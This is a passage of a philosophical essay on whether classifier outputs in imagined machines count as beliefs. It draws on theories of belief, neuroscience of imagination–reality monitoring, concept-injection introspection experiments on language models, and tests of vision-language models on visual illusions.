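The last four are tendencies, which other states can block. On this account, an animal without language can have beliefs if it would express them as assertions once it could speak, though Quilty-Dunn admits he isn't sure how to spell this out.

Quilty-Dunn is willing to assume that seemings, like beliefs, have assertoric force. A state with this force can itself be accurate or inaccurate, as an experience can. A desire can't, even though what a person desires may or may not be the case. If seemings have assertoric force too, it isn't enough to make a representation a belief, and beliefs differ from seemings in that they combine directly with other states, as in the example of the hungry person and the apple.

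By this standard, the robot's estimate is the best candidate for a belief among the three machines' states. The planner might combine "there is a dog at the door" with "dogs get the large bowl" and work out which bowl to fill. The network's 0.62 affects the choice of bowl only through the estimate, much as a seeming would affect action only through a belief. In the cat flap, the 0.62 leads directly to an action, but the machine draws no inferences that could use it as a premise and has no separate desire that it could combine with.

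### Dispositions to act and reason

A dispositional theory identifies believing with a tendency to act and react in certain ways, whatever internal states cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. If he behaves like everyone else, it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what goes on in his head.

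It is hard to say which tendency goes with which belief. A person who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella, or she may leave it behind because she likes getting wet. In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker allowed for this by defining believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true.

Byrne gives one counterexample in which the definition attributes a belief that someone lacks, and another in which it excludes a belief that someone has. Suppose a man wants a beer and is disposed to get himself one, and all his beliefs about the beer and the fridge are true. The fridge once belonged to Stalnaker, but the man has never heard this. His actions would satisfy his desires in a world where the fridge had belonged to Stalnaker and his other beliefs were true, because he lives in that world. The definition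 therefore implies, wrongly, that he believes the fridge belonged to Stalnaker. Now suppose a woman believes that she is not disposed to act in ways that satisfy her desires. If this were true, she would not be disposed to satisfy them, so the definition implies that she doesn't believe it.

Stalnaker expected his definition to need refining, but the first counterexample shows how easily machines would count as having beliefs under it. Suppose we say that the cat flap wants to admit cats. Unlocking would satisfy that desire if there were a cat outside, so the flap believes that there is one. But unlocking would satisfy the desire just as well if there were a cat outside and the flap came from a factory in Leeds, so if it did come from Leeds, the flap would believe that too. We would also have no grounds for attributing the desire to the flap, since the only wish to admit cats that we know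 about is the owner's.

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, offers a broader theory, inspired by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that includes dispositions to have certain experiences and to think in certain ways, as well as dispositions to behave. A woman who believes that there is beer in her fridge is disposed to say so, to go there when she wants one, to feel surprised if she finds none, and to draw conclusions from there being some. Such dispositions make up the stereotype of the belief. On this theory, to believe something is to match its stereotype well enough in the respects that matter, so believing is like having a personality trait, which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. The wider range of dispositions also helps account for people who hide what they think. A Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong might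 never have said so, but he could still have felt disapproval in private.

Byrne replies with the example of a woman who fits the stereotype for believing that there is beer in her fridge but doesn't believe it. She tells people that there is beer in her fridge to deceive them, and she repeats the sentence to herself to keep up the story. When she wants a beer, she goes to the fridge for a frosted glass. She believes that the fridge contains some Moosehead Lime and that Moosehead Lime is a beer, but she hasn't connected these two beliefs. Opening the fridge would prompt her to connect them, so she would be surprised to find no beer.

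Schwitzgebel could answer that a woman in this position does believe that she has beer, and just hasn't noticed that she does. Byrne's other example is harder to answer. An animal without language might believe that it is awake, but it can't feel surprise at discovering that it is asleep, and it may be bad at drawing conclusions, so it has almost none of the stereotypical dispositions. Moore and Botterill (2023) also reject the theory in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and regard the added dispositions as a small adjustment to an old account.

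If the theory is right, belief in a machine will be a matter of degree. The printer produces words that resemble a report about a cat, but it wouldn't produce them in answer to a question or withhold them from someone it had reason to mislead. The cat flap has one relevant disposition, to unlock. The robot could match much more of the stereotype, and its designers could bring it closer by making it look again, as surprised people often do, whenever it finds something that its estimate made improbable.

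### The interpreter's view

Daniel Dennett also looked to patterns of behaviour, but asked what an observer gains by describing them in terms of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics to predict a diver's path. We can use knowledge of how the heart and lungs normally work to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise as she runs uphill. But to predict that a woman will board up her windows and stock up on food, it is best to suppose that she believes a hurricane is coming, wants to stay safe, and acts sensibly given both. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if this method reveals patterns in its behaviour that would be very hard to find by the other two methods.

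In Dennett's theory, a system can have a belief without having any representation to which something could be added. A chess program might nearly always bring its queen out early even though it contains no instruction or goal to do so, because the habit results from many other features of the program. An observer could still predict its moves by supposing that it thinks the queen should come out early. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

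Attributing beliefs to the cat flap doesn't help us predict what it does, because the simple rule "It unlocks when the output is above 0.6" already predicts everything it does. Supposing that it believes there is a cat outside and wants to let the cat in would make our predictions worse, because we might then expect it to learn from its mistakes after letting in the neighbours' dog several times. But if the robot's planner weighed many sources of evidence and many goals, supposing that the robot thinks there is a dog at the door might be the only practical way to predict what it will do next.

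Donald Davidson held that a being has beliefs only if it produces behaviour that an observer could come to understand as meaningful and rational speech. By that standard, none of the three machines has beliefs, since the printer's fixed labels are hardly a language.

Davidson and Dennett both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may fit a system equally well, and the cat flap is a small example. Suppose an engineer halves the network's scores before the softmax step, which lowers this output to 0.56 and keeps the flap locked. If she had instead raised the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.69, the flap would have stayed locked for exactly the same photographs. We could say that the first change makes the flap less sure that there is a cat and that the second makes it more anxious to keep dogs out. Its behaviour favours neither description, which is a reason to doubt that it has a belief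 distinct from a desire.

### Answering to the truth

Believing that there is a cat at the door when there isn't one is a mistake, but wishing or imagining that there is one isn't. Some philosophers think that being open to this kind of mistake is part of what makes a state a belief. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argued in 2005 that thinking of an attitude as a belief already involves thinking of it as correct only if its content is true. Truth isn't the only standard, though. Byrne points out that something is still wrong with a true belief if it comes from reading tea leaves.

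A standard of accuracy can't by itself distinguish believing from perceiving, because perceptions can be inaccurate too. It can't distinguish the three machines either, because their classifiers all learned from the same labelled photographs. A more promising idea is that a belief must be able to change when evidence goes against it.

Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, defends this idea with an argument that moves from what a believer ought to do to what she can do:

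1. If strong enough evidence is available against a belief, rationality requires the believer to revise it.
2. If rationality requires her to revise a state, then she is able to revise it.
3. So every belief is a state that the believer is able to revise.

The subject's mind, working as it does, must be able to make the revision, but it need not actually make it. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, and strong emotion or inattention may similarly keep someone from giving up a belief that they are capable of giving up. The revision must also be a rational response to the evidence. Helton imagines someone who reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured an extraterrestrial, falls off his chair in shock and hits his head. If the blow destroys his belief that there are no extraterrestrials, the evidence has led to the change, but he hasn't revised his belief rationally.

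This view conflicts with the claim that the woman with the ruler believes the Müller-Lyer lines to be unequal. She is calm and attending to the lines and the ruler, but one line still looks longer. If no measurement could change that, given how her mind works, then Helton's condition implies that the look is not a belief. Byrne and Quilty-Dunn would have to reject one of Helton's premises, and the second, that being obliged to do something implies being able to do it, is the more vulnerable. A debtor may be obliged to repay money that she doesn't have, so Helton needs rational requirements to differ from debts in this respect. Quilty-Dunn also notes that a norm could be essential to belief even if people usually, or always, failed to live up to it.

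Helton intends her condition to apply to machines too. In the robot, the barking is evidence against a cat, but it can't change the network's output, so the 0.62 is not a belief. The robot's estimate meets the condition because it falls to 0.29. The printer and the cat flap have no microphones, and nothing available to them contradicts the photograph. Helton accepts that a state passes trivially if no available evidence goes against it. Her condition therefore rules out the 0.62 as a belief in the robot, the best-informed of the three machines, but not in the other two. This result is less strange than it sounds, because she offers revisability only as a necessary condition. A belief may also have to guide action or be available for many kinds of inference, and the printer's output meets neither requirement.

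Evidence can also count against a belief either directly or by casting doubt on its source. Someone who thinks she sees a bison may hear from a reliable source that there are none in the area, or she may learn that something is badly wrong with her eyesight. The robot can respond to barking, which bears directly on whether there is a cat. But suppose it also has a sensor for mud on the lens and uses the reading only to start a wiper. Its estimate could not then respond to evidence that the robot arguably has, and it might fail Helton's condition after all.

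### Acceptance

In much of this literature, "acceptance" means treating a claim as settled for some purpose, not endorsing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's example of someone about to climb a ladder. She may believe all along that it is stable, but she checks it before accepting that it is, because a fall would be serious. Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists often do the reverse, accepting a theory as a basis for research without believing that it is literally true.

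Acceptance is weaker than belief because it doesn't involve taking the claim to be true. But the ladder example shows that a person can also believe something she doesn't yet accept, so neither attitude includes the other.

Something like acceptance is easy to build into a machine. The robot's estimate gives "dog" a probability of 0.71. Suppose it puts out dog food above 0.7 but alerts its owner to a dog only above 0.95. It then treats the matter as settled for feeding but open for alerting its owner. Belief doesn't normally vary with the task in this way. A person who believes there is a dog at the door goes on believing it when she changes tasks, though she may want to be surer before she acts. The cat flap's single threshold is a poorer example of acceptance, because accepting a claim involves ending an inquiry and the flap doesn't conduct one.

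In *Acceptance, Belief and Cognition*, Jarvie (2004) argues that on some traditional assumptions about perception and belief, nobody could rationally revise a belief in light of new experience. The problem is how a mind could recognise a conflict between its thoughts and its perceptions. Since people do revise their opinions, he proposes that the mind normally processes contents without marking them as true or even plausible, which he calls acceptance. He reserves the word "belief" for decisions that a person makes after noticing a conflict.

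On this account, the robot might accept "cat" until it hears the barking and form a belief only when it settles the conflict. The printer and the flap never detect a conflict, so at most they could have acceptance. Jarvie himself is unsure whether the proposal solves his problem. It would also have the implausible consequence that most people don't believe they have heads, since they have never had to settle a conflict about whether they do.

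### Where each theory finds a belief

| Theory | Printer | Robot | Cat flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional profile (Quilty-Dunn) | No, as the output has no effects | Perhaps the estimate, which can serve as a premise | No, as there are no inferences or desires |
| Satisfying desires (Stalnaker) | No, unless printing satisfies a desire | The estimate, if the robot has desires | Yes, if the flap has desires |
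| Stereotype (Schwitzgebel) | Almost no match | A partial match | Almost no match |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | No, as a simple rule predicts it | Yes, if the planner is complex enough | No, as a simple rule predicts it |
| Revisability (Helton) | Passes trivially, but may fail other conditions | The estimate passes and the 0.62 fails | Passes trivially, but may fail other conditions |
| Settling conflicts (Jarvie) | No | The estimate, after the barking | No |

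On most of the theories that count the robot as having a belief, the belief lies in the estimate or in the robot's behaviour as a whole, not in the network's output. That output could still be a perception. It depends on a present stimulus and can be wrong, and if the classifier had the right constancies, it would have them in all three machines. So the robot might perceive a cat, in the sense of having a perceptual state with that content, while believing that the animal is a dog. A supporter of seemings would describe the woman with the ruler in much the same way.

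### Bacteria and thermostats

The cat flap has a belief only under Stalnaker's definition, which it meets because its output leads to an action that suits a desire. An obvious objection is that many simple things behave the same way. A tap below the knee makes the leg kick, and a thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold, but neither the knee nor the thermostat seems to believe anything.

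Fred Dretske's example of marine bacteria is more difficult, because their internal state plausibly represents something. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downwards, so bacteria that swim towards it move into deeper water, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. The magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is, and they guide the bacteria there. Dretske nevertheless denied that the bacteria have beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a believer needs many such systems, joined together, ready to guide behaviour, and acquired partly by learning from associations.

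The flap does better than the bacteria in one respect, since its classifier learned to associate pointed ears with cats, but it has only one system and one response. An engineer could add a switch for admitting cats or keeping them out, so that the same output would lead to opposite actions depending on the goal, which resembles how beliefs combine with desires. But one goal set by someone else is evidently not enough for belief, since many thermostats have a similar switch for heating and cooling. A reading of 25 °C starts the air conditioner in one setting and does nothing in the other.

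The objection therefore shows that driving an action isn't enough to make a representation a belief, but not how much more is needed. Dretske thought there was no deep fact about how rich the system must be, and that drawing the line was partly a decision about how to use the word "belief". The robot is closer to having beliefs than the flap because its estimate draws on several sources and serves several purposes, and each further source or purpose would bring it closer.

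### Whether plugging in a wire can create a belief

The other objection is that it seems odd for a state to become a belief because of what happens to it after the network has produced it. All three machines produce the output 0.62 by the same calculation, and connecting the printer's classifier to a planning program would not change that calculation.

Functionalists reply that some kinds are defined by what their members can do. Whether an object is a cube depends only on its shape, but whether it is a hard drive depends on what it can do when connected to a computer, and it might store data with magnets or lasers. If beliefs are like hard drives, we should expect their connections to matter. But a hard drive is still a hard drive when it is lying in a drawer, so perhaps the printer's output is a belief even without those connections.

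If an engineer disconnects the robot's motors, its estimate can still combine with its rules about food, so the estimate resembles the belief of a person who has suddenly become paralysed. The printer's output has no such connections. An engineer could use the number to set the volume of a radio as easily as to choose a bowl.

Byrne would not accept that beliefs are like hard drives. A metal cylinder tends to roll when it is lying on its side, but this tendency is a consequence of its shape, which is what makes it a cylinder. Believing that it is raining might likewise produce tendencies without consisting in them. Byrne prefers to explain belief through knowledge, and adopts Timothy Williamson's suggestion that merely believing something is a botched attempt at knowing it. Degrees of confidence don't fit this account, because being 50 per cent confident that a coin will land heads could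 never amount to knowing that it will. If Byrne is right, the 0.62 is the wrong sort of thing to be a belief, whatever uses it. But we would still have to decide what a machine needs in order to know that there is a cat at the door.

The objection applies to representation as well as belief. The number 0.62 is about cats only because of the network's training, and a network with the same weights and a different history might represent something else or nothing at all. Someone who insists that a state's nature can't depend on anything outside it would therefore also have to deny that the network represents cats. She could reply that the training is over and can't be changed, while a wire can be added or removed. But a thing can acquire a new description through a change elsewhere. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, even if nothing in her own body changes.

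## Mechanisms that judge whether a representation is of something real

Connecting a classifier to a planning program lets the classifier's output affect what a robot does, but doesn't help the robot tell a cat at the door from noise in its circuits. If endorsing a representation is a separate step from having it, some mechanism has to do the endorsing. Neuroscientists have looked for such a mechanism in people, who similarly have to tell what they see from what they imagine.

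### A second process

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and others think that seeing involves two processes. One produces first-order activity, such as activity in visual parts of the brain that represents a cat. This activity could come from a cat, from an effort to picture one, or from random firing. A second process, perceptual reality monitoring, judges which of these produced it. On Lau's theory, a person consciously sees the cat only if the second process judges that the activity reliably reflects the world at that moment. The brain might need such a process even if consciousness depended on something else.

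Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain that the need arises because the brain uses the same visual system to see and to imagine. Someone who pictures a sofa turning in a doorway relies on what she has learned about how real sofas look as they turn. A brain with a separate system for imagining would have to store all this knowledge twice. Copying only the current visual state would take fewer resources, but the copy would be useless, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. Imagining with the visual system itself is more efficient, but the same activity can then mean either that there is a sofa in the doorway or that someone is picturing one.

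Recordings from single neurons support this account. *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports that researchers used electrodes in the brains of 16 patients to monitor nearly 1,000 neurons in a region that represents visual objects. The patients looked at 500 pictures and later imagined some of the objects, and nearly half of the same neurons became active again. However, Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) note in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that a program could learn to tell seen objects from imagined ones using only a few of these neurons. The region may therefore contain enough information for reality monitoring, but it is unclear what information the program relied on or whether the rest of the brain uses it too.

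The brain could also use more general cues. Imagined scenes usually have less sensory detail than seen ones, and people usually produce them on purpose. But some images come to mind unintentionally, and people also direct their attention on purpose when they look at real things. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that neither cue always distinguishes imagining from seeing, so the brain probably weighs several cues and adjusts to the task.

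### How the verdict differs from a belief

The woman with the ruler knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, but her visual activity should still pass the check, because it comes from lines on the paper in front of her and misrepresents only their lengths. Activity can come from the world without everything it represents being correct, so she can disbelieve what she sees even though the check worked correctly.

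People can also disagree with the process's judgement. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) mentions lucid dreams, which feel real to dreamers who know they are dreaming, and Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with impaired sight have hallucinations but generally know that these are unreal. In both cases, the process seems to classify the activity as real, while the person believes that it isn't.

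Conversely, people often believe what a mental image shows even though their brain correctly classifies the image as imagined. For example, someone at work may picture her front door and believe that it is blue. That classification gives her no reason to doubt the colour.

The verdict therefore differs from endorsement, and it is close to what supporters of seemings need. It could explain why a cat someone sees seems to be there and a cat she pictures doesn't, without requiring her to believe anything. Byrne and Quilty-Dunn could reply that a representation becomes a perceptual belief by passing the check. On that view, the lucid dreamer has a false belief that she inhibits or doesn't endorse. A monitoring process is compatible with both views.

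### Confusing imagined stripes with real ones

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) sets out three explanations of how the brain might handle such a situation, each with a different prediction.

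If the brain separates seeing from imagining, imagining a pattern should not affect whether people judge a faint pattern to be real. If it attributes any matching input to the imagination, as Perky's result suggests, they should judge the pattern real less often. If it adds the two signals and compares the total with a threshold, they should judge it real more often. Suppose the threshold is 10, a faint pattern contributes 7 and imagining the same pattern contributes 4. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but their total of 11 exceeds it.

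Dijkstra and Fleming asked 272 people online to imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, real stripes slowly appeared, either at the same tilt as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. They tested each person only once, because people who suspect that a real pattern may appear start looking for it. When the tilts matched, 41 per cent of people judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25 per cent when the tilts differed. Among the people whose imagined stripes matched, those who judged that they had seen something real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on average compared with 2.16.

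These results fit the explanation that the signals add up. But people might have mistakenly rated the real stripes instead of their imagery, so a second experiment with 339 people showed no stripes at all. Those who wrongly thought there had been stripes still gave higher vividness ratings, 2.80 compared with 2.29. Expectation doesn't seem to explain the effect either. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) reports three earlier experiments in which imagining a pattern made people more inclined to report that same pattern, whatever they expected to see.

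In 2025, Dijkstra and colleagues published a brain-imaging study in *Neuron*. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, 26 people looked for diagonal stripes in noise while imagining stripes at the same tilt or at right angles to it. Real stripes were present half the time. When people imagined the stripes they were looking for, they more often reported seeing them, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps identify objects and faces, predicted whether they would judge the stripes to be real, even when there were none.

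When this activity rose, so did activity in another region, the anterior insula. The researchers suggest that the fusiform gyrus adds up the signals from seeing and imagining, and that the anterior insula compares the sum with a threshold. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, also take the study to show that higher regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus. But the scans show only that the activity and the judgments are correlated. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real.

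It is also unclear how far a person's beliefs affect the verdict. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not think it is real, because pink elephants don't exist. If this knowledge changes the verdict itself, the process is more like ordinary belief formation. If the elephant still seems real but the person doesn't believe it is, the case is more like a known illusion. Experiments with stripes in noise can't distinguish these possibilities, because the stripes are equally plausible at either tilt.

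People's confidence gives some idea of how much they can correct for such mistakes. In the 2024 study, Dijkstra and colleagues had 102 people look for stripes while imagining the same stripes, imagining stripes at right angles, or imagining nothing, and rate their confidence after each answer. They repeated the experiment with 111 others. A person who knew that imagining stripes tended to make her see them could allow for this by being less confident when she reported any. Instead, confidence shifted along with the answers, as though the stripes had become easier to see. When asked at the end, participants showed some awareness that their imagery had influenced them, but this was unrelated to their confidence on individual trials. Unlike the woman with the ruler, who can measure the lines in front of her, they had no way to check a particular trial, so knowing about the general effect was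 of little use.

### Discriminators, alarms and confidence estimates

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator, which resembles a reality monitor, receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's pictures and outputs the probability that the picture it received is a real photograph. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that the brain learns in a similar way, using a mechanism that distinguishes reality from imagination.

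Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures, and a certain kind of picture is twice as common among the photographs. The best output for that kind is 2/3. The goal of training is for the generator's pictures to be exactly like the photographs, at which point the best output for every picture is 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The training program uses the discriminator's output to adjust the generator's weights so that later pictures will get higher scores. The discriminator is thus used mainly to make the generator's pictures more convincing, unlike a person's reality monitoring, which helps her avoid acting on what she merely imagines.

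Engineers often discard the discriminator after training, and nothing uses its output from then on. Even if they kept it and connected it to a robot, its output would indicate whether an image is a real photograph, not whether the thing pictured is there now. A photograph of a cat that died ten years ago should pass as real, but it is no evidence that there is a cat at the door.

Detectors of unfamiliar input use a network's input, activations or outputs to score how much the input differs from the training data. For the two-feature classifier, a simple detector could add the two features and raise an alarm if the total was below 0.5. The photograph with both pointed ears and a long muzzle totals 2 and would pass, but a teapot that activates neither feature totals 0 and would set off the alarm. If the alarm made the robot ignore the label and look again, that would resemble withholding endorsement,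 but just recording the alarm would not. The detector also measures whether an input is familiar, not whether it shows something real. A real cat in strange lighting might set off the alarm, while a video of an ordinary cat would not.

Confidence estimates concern whether an answer is right. The classifier's 0.62 is part of its answer, but a language model can produce a separate estimate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to take a question and output the probability that they knew the answer. Other researchers trained AI assistants to decline questions that they couldn't answer correctly, so in these assistants the judgment affects whether they answer.

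In one model, the mechanism that judged whether a person or thing was familiar seemed to work separately from those that retrieved facts about it. That separation makes the familiarity mechanism a better candidate than the softmax output for a second step of endorsement, but it still doesn't identify where a representation came from. The experiments with stripes show that people, too, can be highly confident because of something they imagined.

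### Injecting a concept into a model

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, ran experiments in 2025 that come closer to testing for reality monitoring. He put representations into Anthropic's Claude models that did not come from the models' input, and asked the models whether they detected anything.

He obtained a pattern for "dust" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then scaled this pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations in one layer while the model responded to a new question. In the prompt, he explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way and asked whether the model detected one. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept.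 Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the injection from reading the word in its own answer.

With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. To test whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The number of yes answers didn't rise. The model found random patterns harder to detect, reporting them in 9 of 100 trials even when they were much stronger. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

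In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its words without producing a correct report. In another, a very strong injection of "dust" led it to describe a faint speck of dust as though one were in front of it. This resembles how vivid imagery can make people report stripes that aren't there. The comparison is loose because very strong injections also make the models produce garbled text, so the speck of dust may just reflect a damaged computation.

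Lindsey then tested whether an injected concept replaced what a model was reading. He gave each model 50 sentences and injected an unrelated word into the activations for each sentence. When asked what word it was thinking about, the model could often name something related to the injected word. When asked to repeat the sentence, it could often do so exactly. All the models did much better than chance at getting both right. But they may not need to judge that the sentence is real and the "thought" isn't. Lindsey suggests they may draw on different layers for the two requests, or on different parts of the information in the same layers.

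Another experiment provides better evidence of a check that affects what a model does. Lindsey replaced the model's response to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations from before the response, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the response, didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its earlier activations, and altering them can mislead it. But the model was only judging whether it had intended to say a word, not whether the thing the word refers to was present.

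These abilities probably don't come from a single monitor, because detection of injected concepts worked best about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, while the check on unintended words depended on a layer slightly past the middle. Lindsey also says he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states as states. A simpler possibility is that some units respond when activations are unusual for the context. The mechanism would then be an internal version of the alarm for unfamiliar input.

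A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials contain no injection. It scores whether the model detects an injection separately from whether it can name the concept. This distinction is useful because a model could detect something unusual without representing what it was. Researchers also disagree about what to call the ability. Song and colleagues argue that introspection must give a system more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the alternatives. A model that only draws conclusions from its own text doesn't meet it.

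When a model reports an injected thought about dust, the report doesn't imply that there is any dust. The successful trials are therefore some evidence that a network can represent something without treating it as a fact about its input. They are weak evidence for a general ability because the success rate is low, and a correct report doesn't show that the model believes what it reports.

### Monitoring and belief as separate indicators

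Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published a list of 14 indicators of consciousness in AI systems in 2023. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that they drew the indicators from several scientific theories and concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building systems that had the indicators. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes the indicators, which aren't proof of consciousness, as a basis for adjusting how likely we think a system is to be conscious.

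One item on the 2023 list is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another is agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong disposition to update those beliefs in line with the results of the monitoring. A machine could have the first without the second, for example if it recorded the results but never used them. The second item requires only a disposition to update, which other evidence can outweigh. Someone looking at an illusion may still be disposed to believe what she sees, even after measuring the lines and finding that they are not as they appear.

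The robot at the door shows how the two could work together. Its classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.62. Suppose a monitor gives a probability of 0.9 that the activations come from the scene and not from noise. Noise would be no evidence either way, so in that case the robot would put the chance of a cat at 0.5. Its overall estimate should therefore be 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.61. If the monitor's probability were only 0.2, the estimate would be about 0.52. Now suppose the monitor's probability is 0.9 and the microphone picks up the same barking as before. The estimate for "cat" falls from 0.61 to 0.28, but the monitor's probability stays at 0.9. The robot now has a representation of a cat that has passed the monitor's check, while its estimate favours a dog.

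## Visual illusions as a test of whether models separate how things look from how they are

The robot whose classifier favours a cat while its estimate favours a dog is invented, but illusions let experimenters look for the same split in real models. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, has one correct answer about how long its lines are and another about how long they look. A model that gave both answers for the right reasons would have something like the two states of the woman with the ruler.

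### Networks that have only the picture

The first experiments used networks that process only images. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues took a network trained to predict the next frame of a video and showed it the rotating snakes illusion, a still drawing of coiled patterns that people see turning. The network's predictions also contained rotation. A year later, Alexander Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct their colours, made some of the same errors about brightness and colour as people.

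Networks can pick up such errors while learning to be accurate. For example, a network might learn to judge a surface's lightness by comparing it with the brightest surface nearby. Suppose a drawing contains two identical grey squares that each reflect 40 units of light, one next to a patch that reflects 50 and the other next to a patch that reflects 100. A network that applied this rule to each half of the drawing separately would rate the squares at 0.8 and 0.4. Those ratings would be correct if the two halves were lit differently, but they are wrong for a drawing on an evenly lit page. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) cites a March 2026 *Journal of Vision* paper whose title reports that a network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions.

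The errors appear in models' internal representations as well as in their output. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) traced illusions through the layers of networks that remove noise. Switching off the channels that responded to an illusion changed the networks' other internal representations, so these channels had a causal role in the networks' processing.

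None of these can be known illusions. The network that rates the squares at 0.8 and 0.4 has no independent way to measure them, was not trained on text about the figure and makes no second estimate of the same squares. We could call its output a false perception or a false belief, since nothing in its behaviour favours one name over the other. Vision-language models at least have other sources of information, including the large amount of text they were trained on and what users tell them.

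### Asking both questions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, put both questions to two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 25 classic illusions in three versions: the illusion itself, one with the inducing elements (the parts of a drawing that cause the illusion) reversed, and a control without those elements. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins made the other line look longer. He made four drawings of each version, in different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 new images.

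He asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure they ran as follows:

1. A false statement that one line is slightly longer, then "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. A neutral question about which line looks longer.
3. The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances.
4. A question about which line is actually longer.
5. A question about the look, after telling the model that the figure is an illusion.
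6. The same, after telling it that this is an illusion of length.
7. The same, after giving it the illusion's name.
8. A true statement that the lines are the same length, then "Even so, which line looks longer?"

Watanabe worded each question in three ways and asked each version 16 times per image, with each model's thinking (the reasoning it writes before answering) turned off and on. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers in each of four settings, or 460,800 in all.

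| | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers when told the truth and asked about the look | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Direction measure D when told the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect when told the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

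The models seem to behave like the woman with the ruler. They answer that the lines are equal, but even after being given the truth, they still answer that one looks longer. Naming the illusion did not change their answers about how the lines look. Only the warning made answers that fit the illusion less common, and its effect was strongest with thinking on.

But the figures of 71 to 89 per cent overstate the case. "Even so" suggests that the answer is not "same", and a model that infers this has to name a side. A model might also prefer the word "top". Watanabe's direction measure, D, accounts for such habits. Of the answers that name a side, D is the share that name the side favoured by the illusion. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the normal drawings, where the illusion favours the top line, and 100 about the reversed ones, where it favours the bottom. If the model always answers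 "top", it names the favoured side 100 times out of 200, so D is 0.5. If it always names the favoured side, D is 1.

Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so most of its 71 per cent probably came from habit or from the wording. Sonnet with thinking averaged 0.85, but results varied a lot between figures. Sonnet scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure with thinking on or off. In the Ponzo figure, where converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, its side answers were close to an even split.

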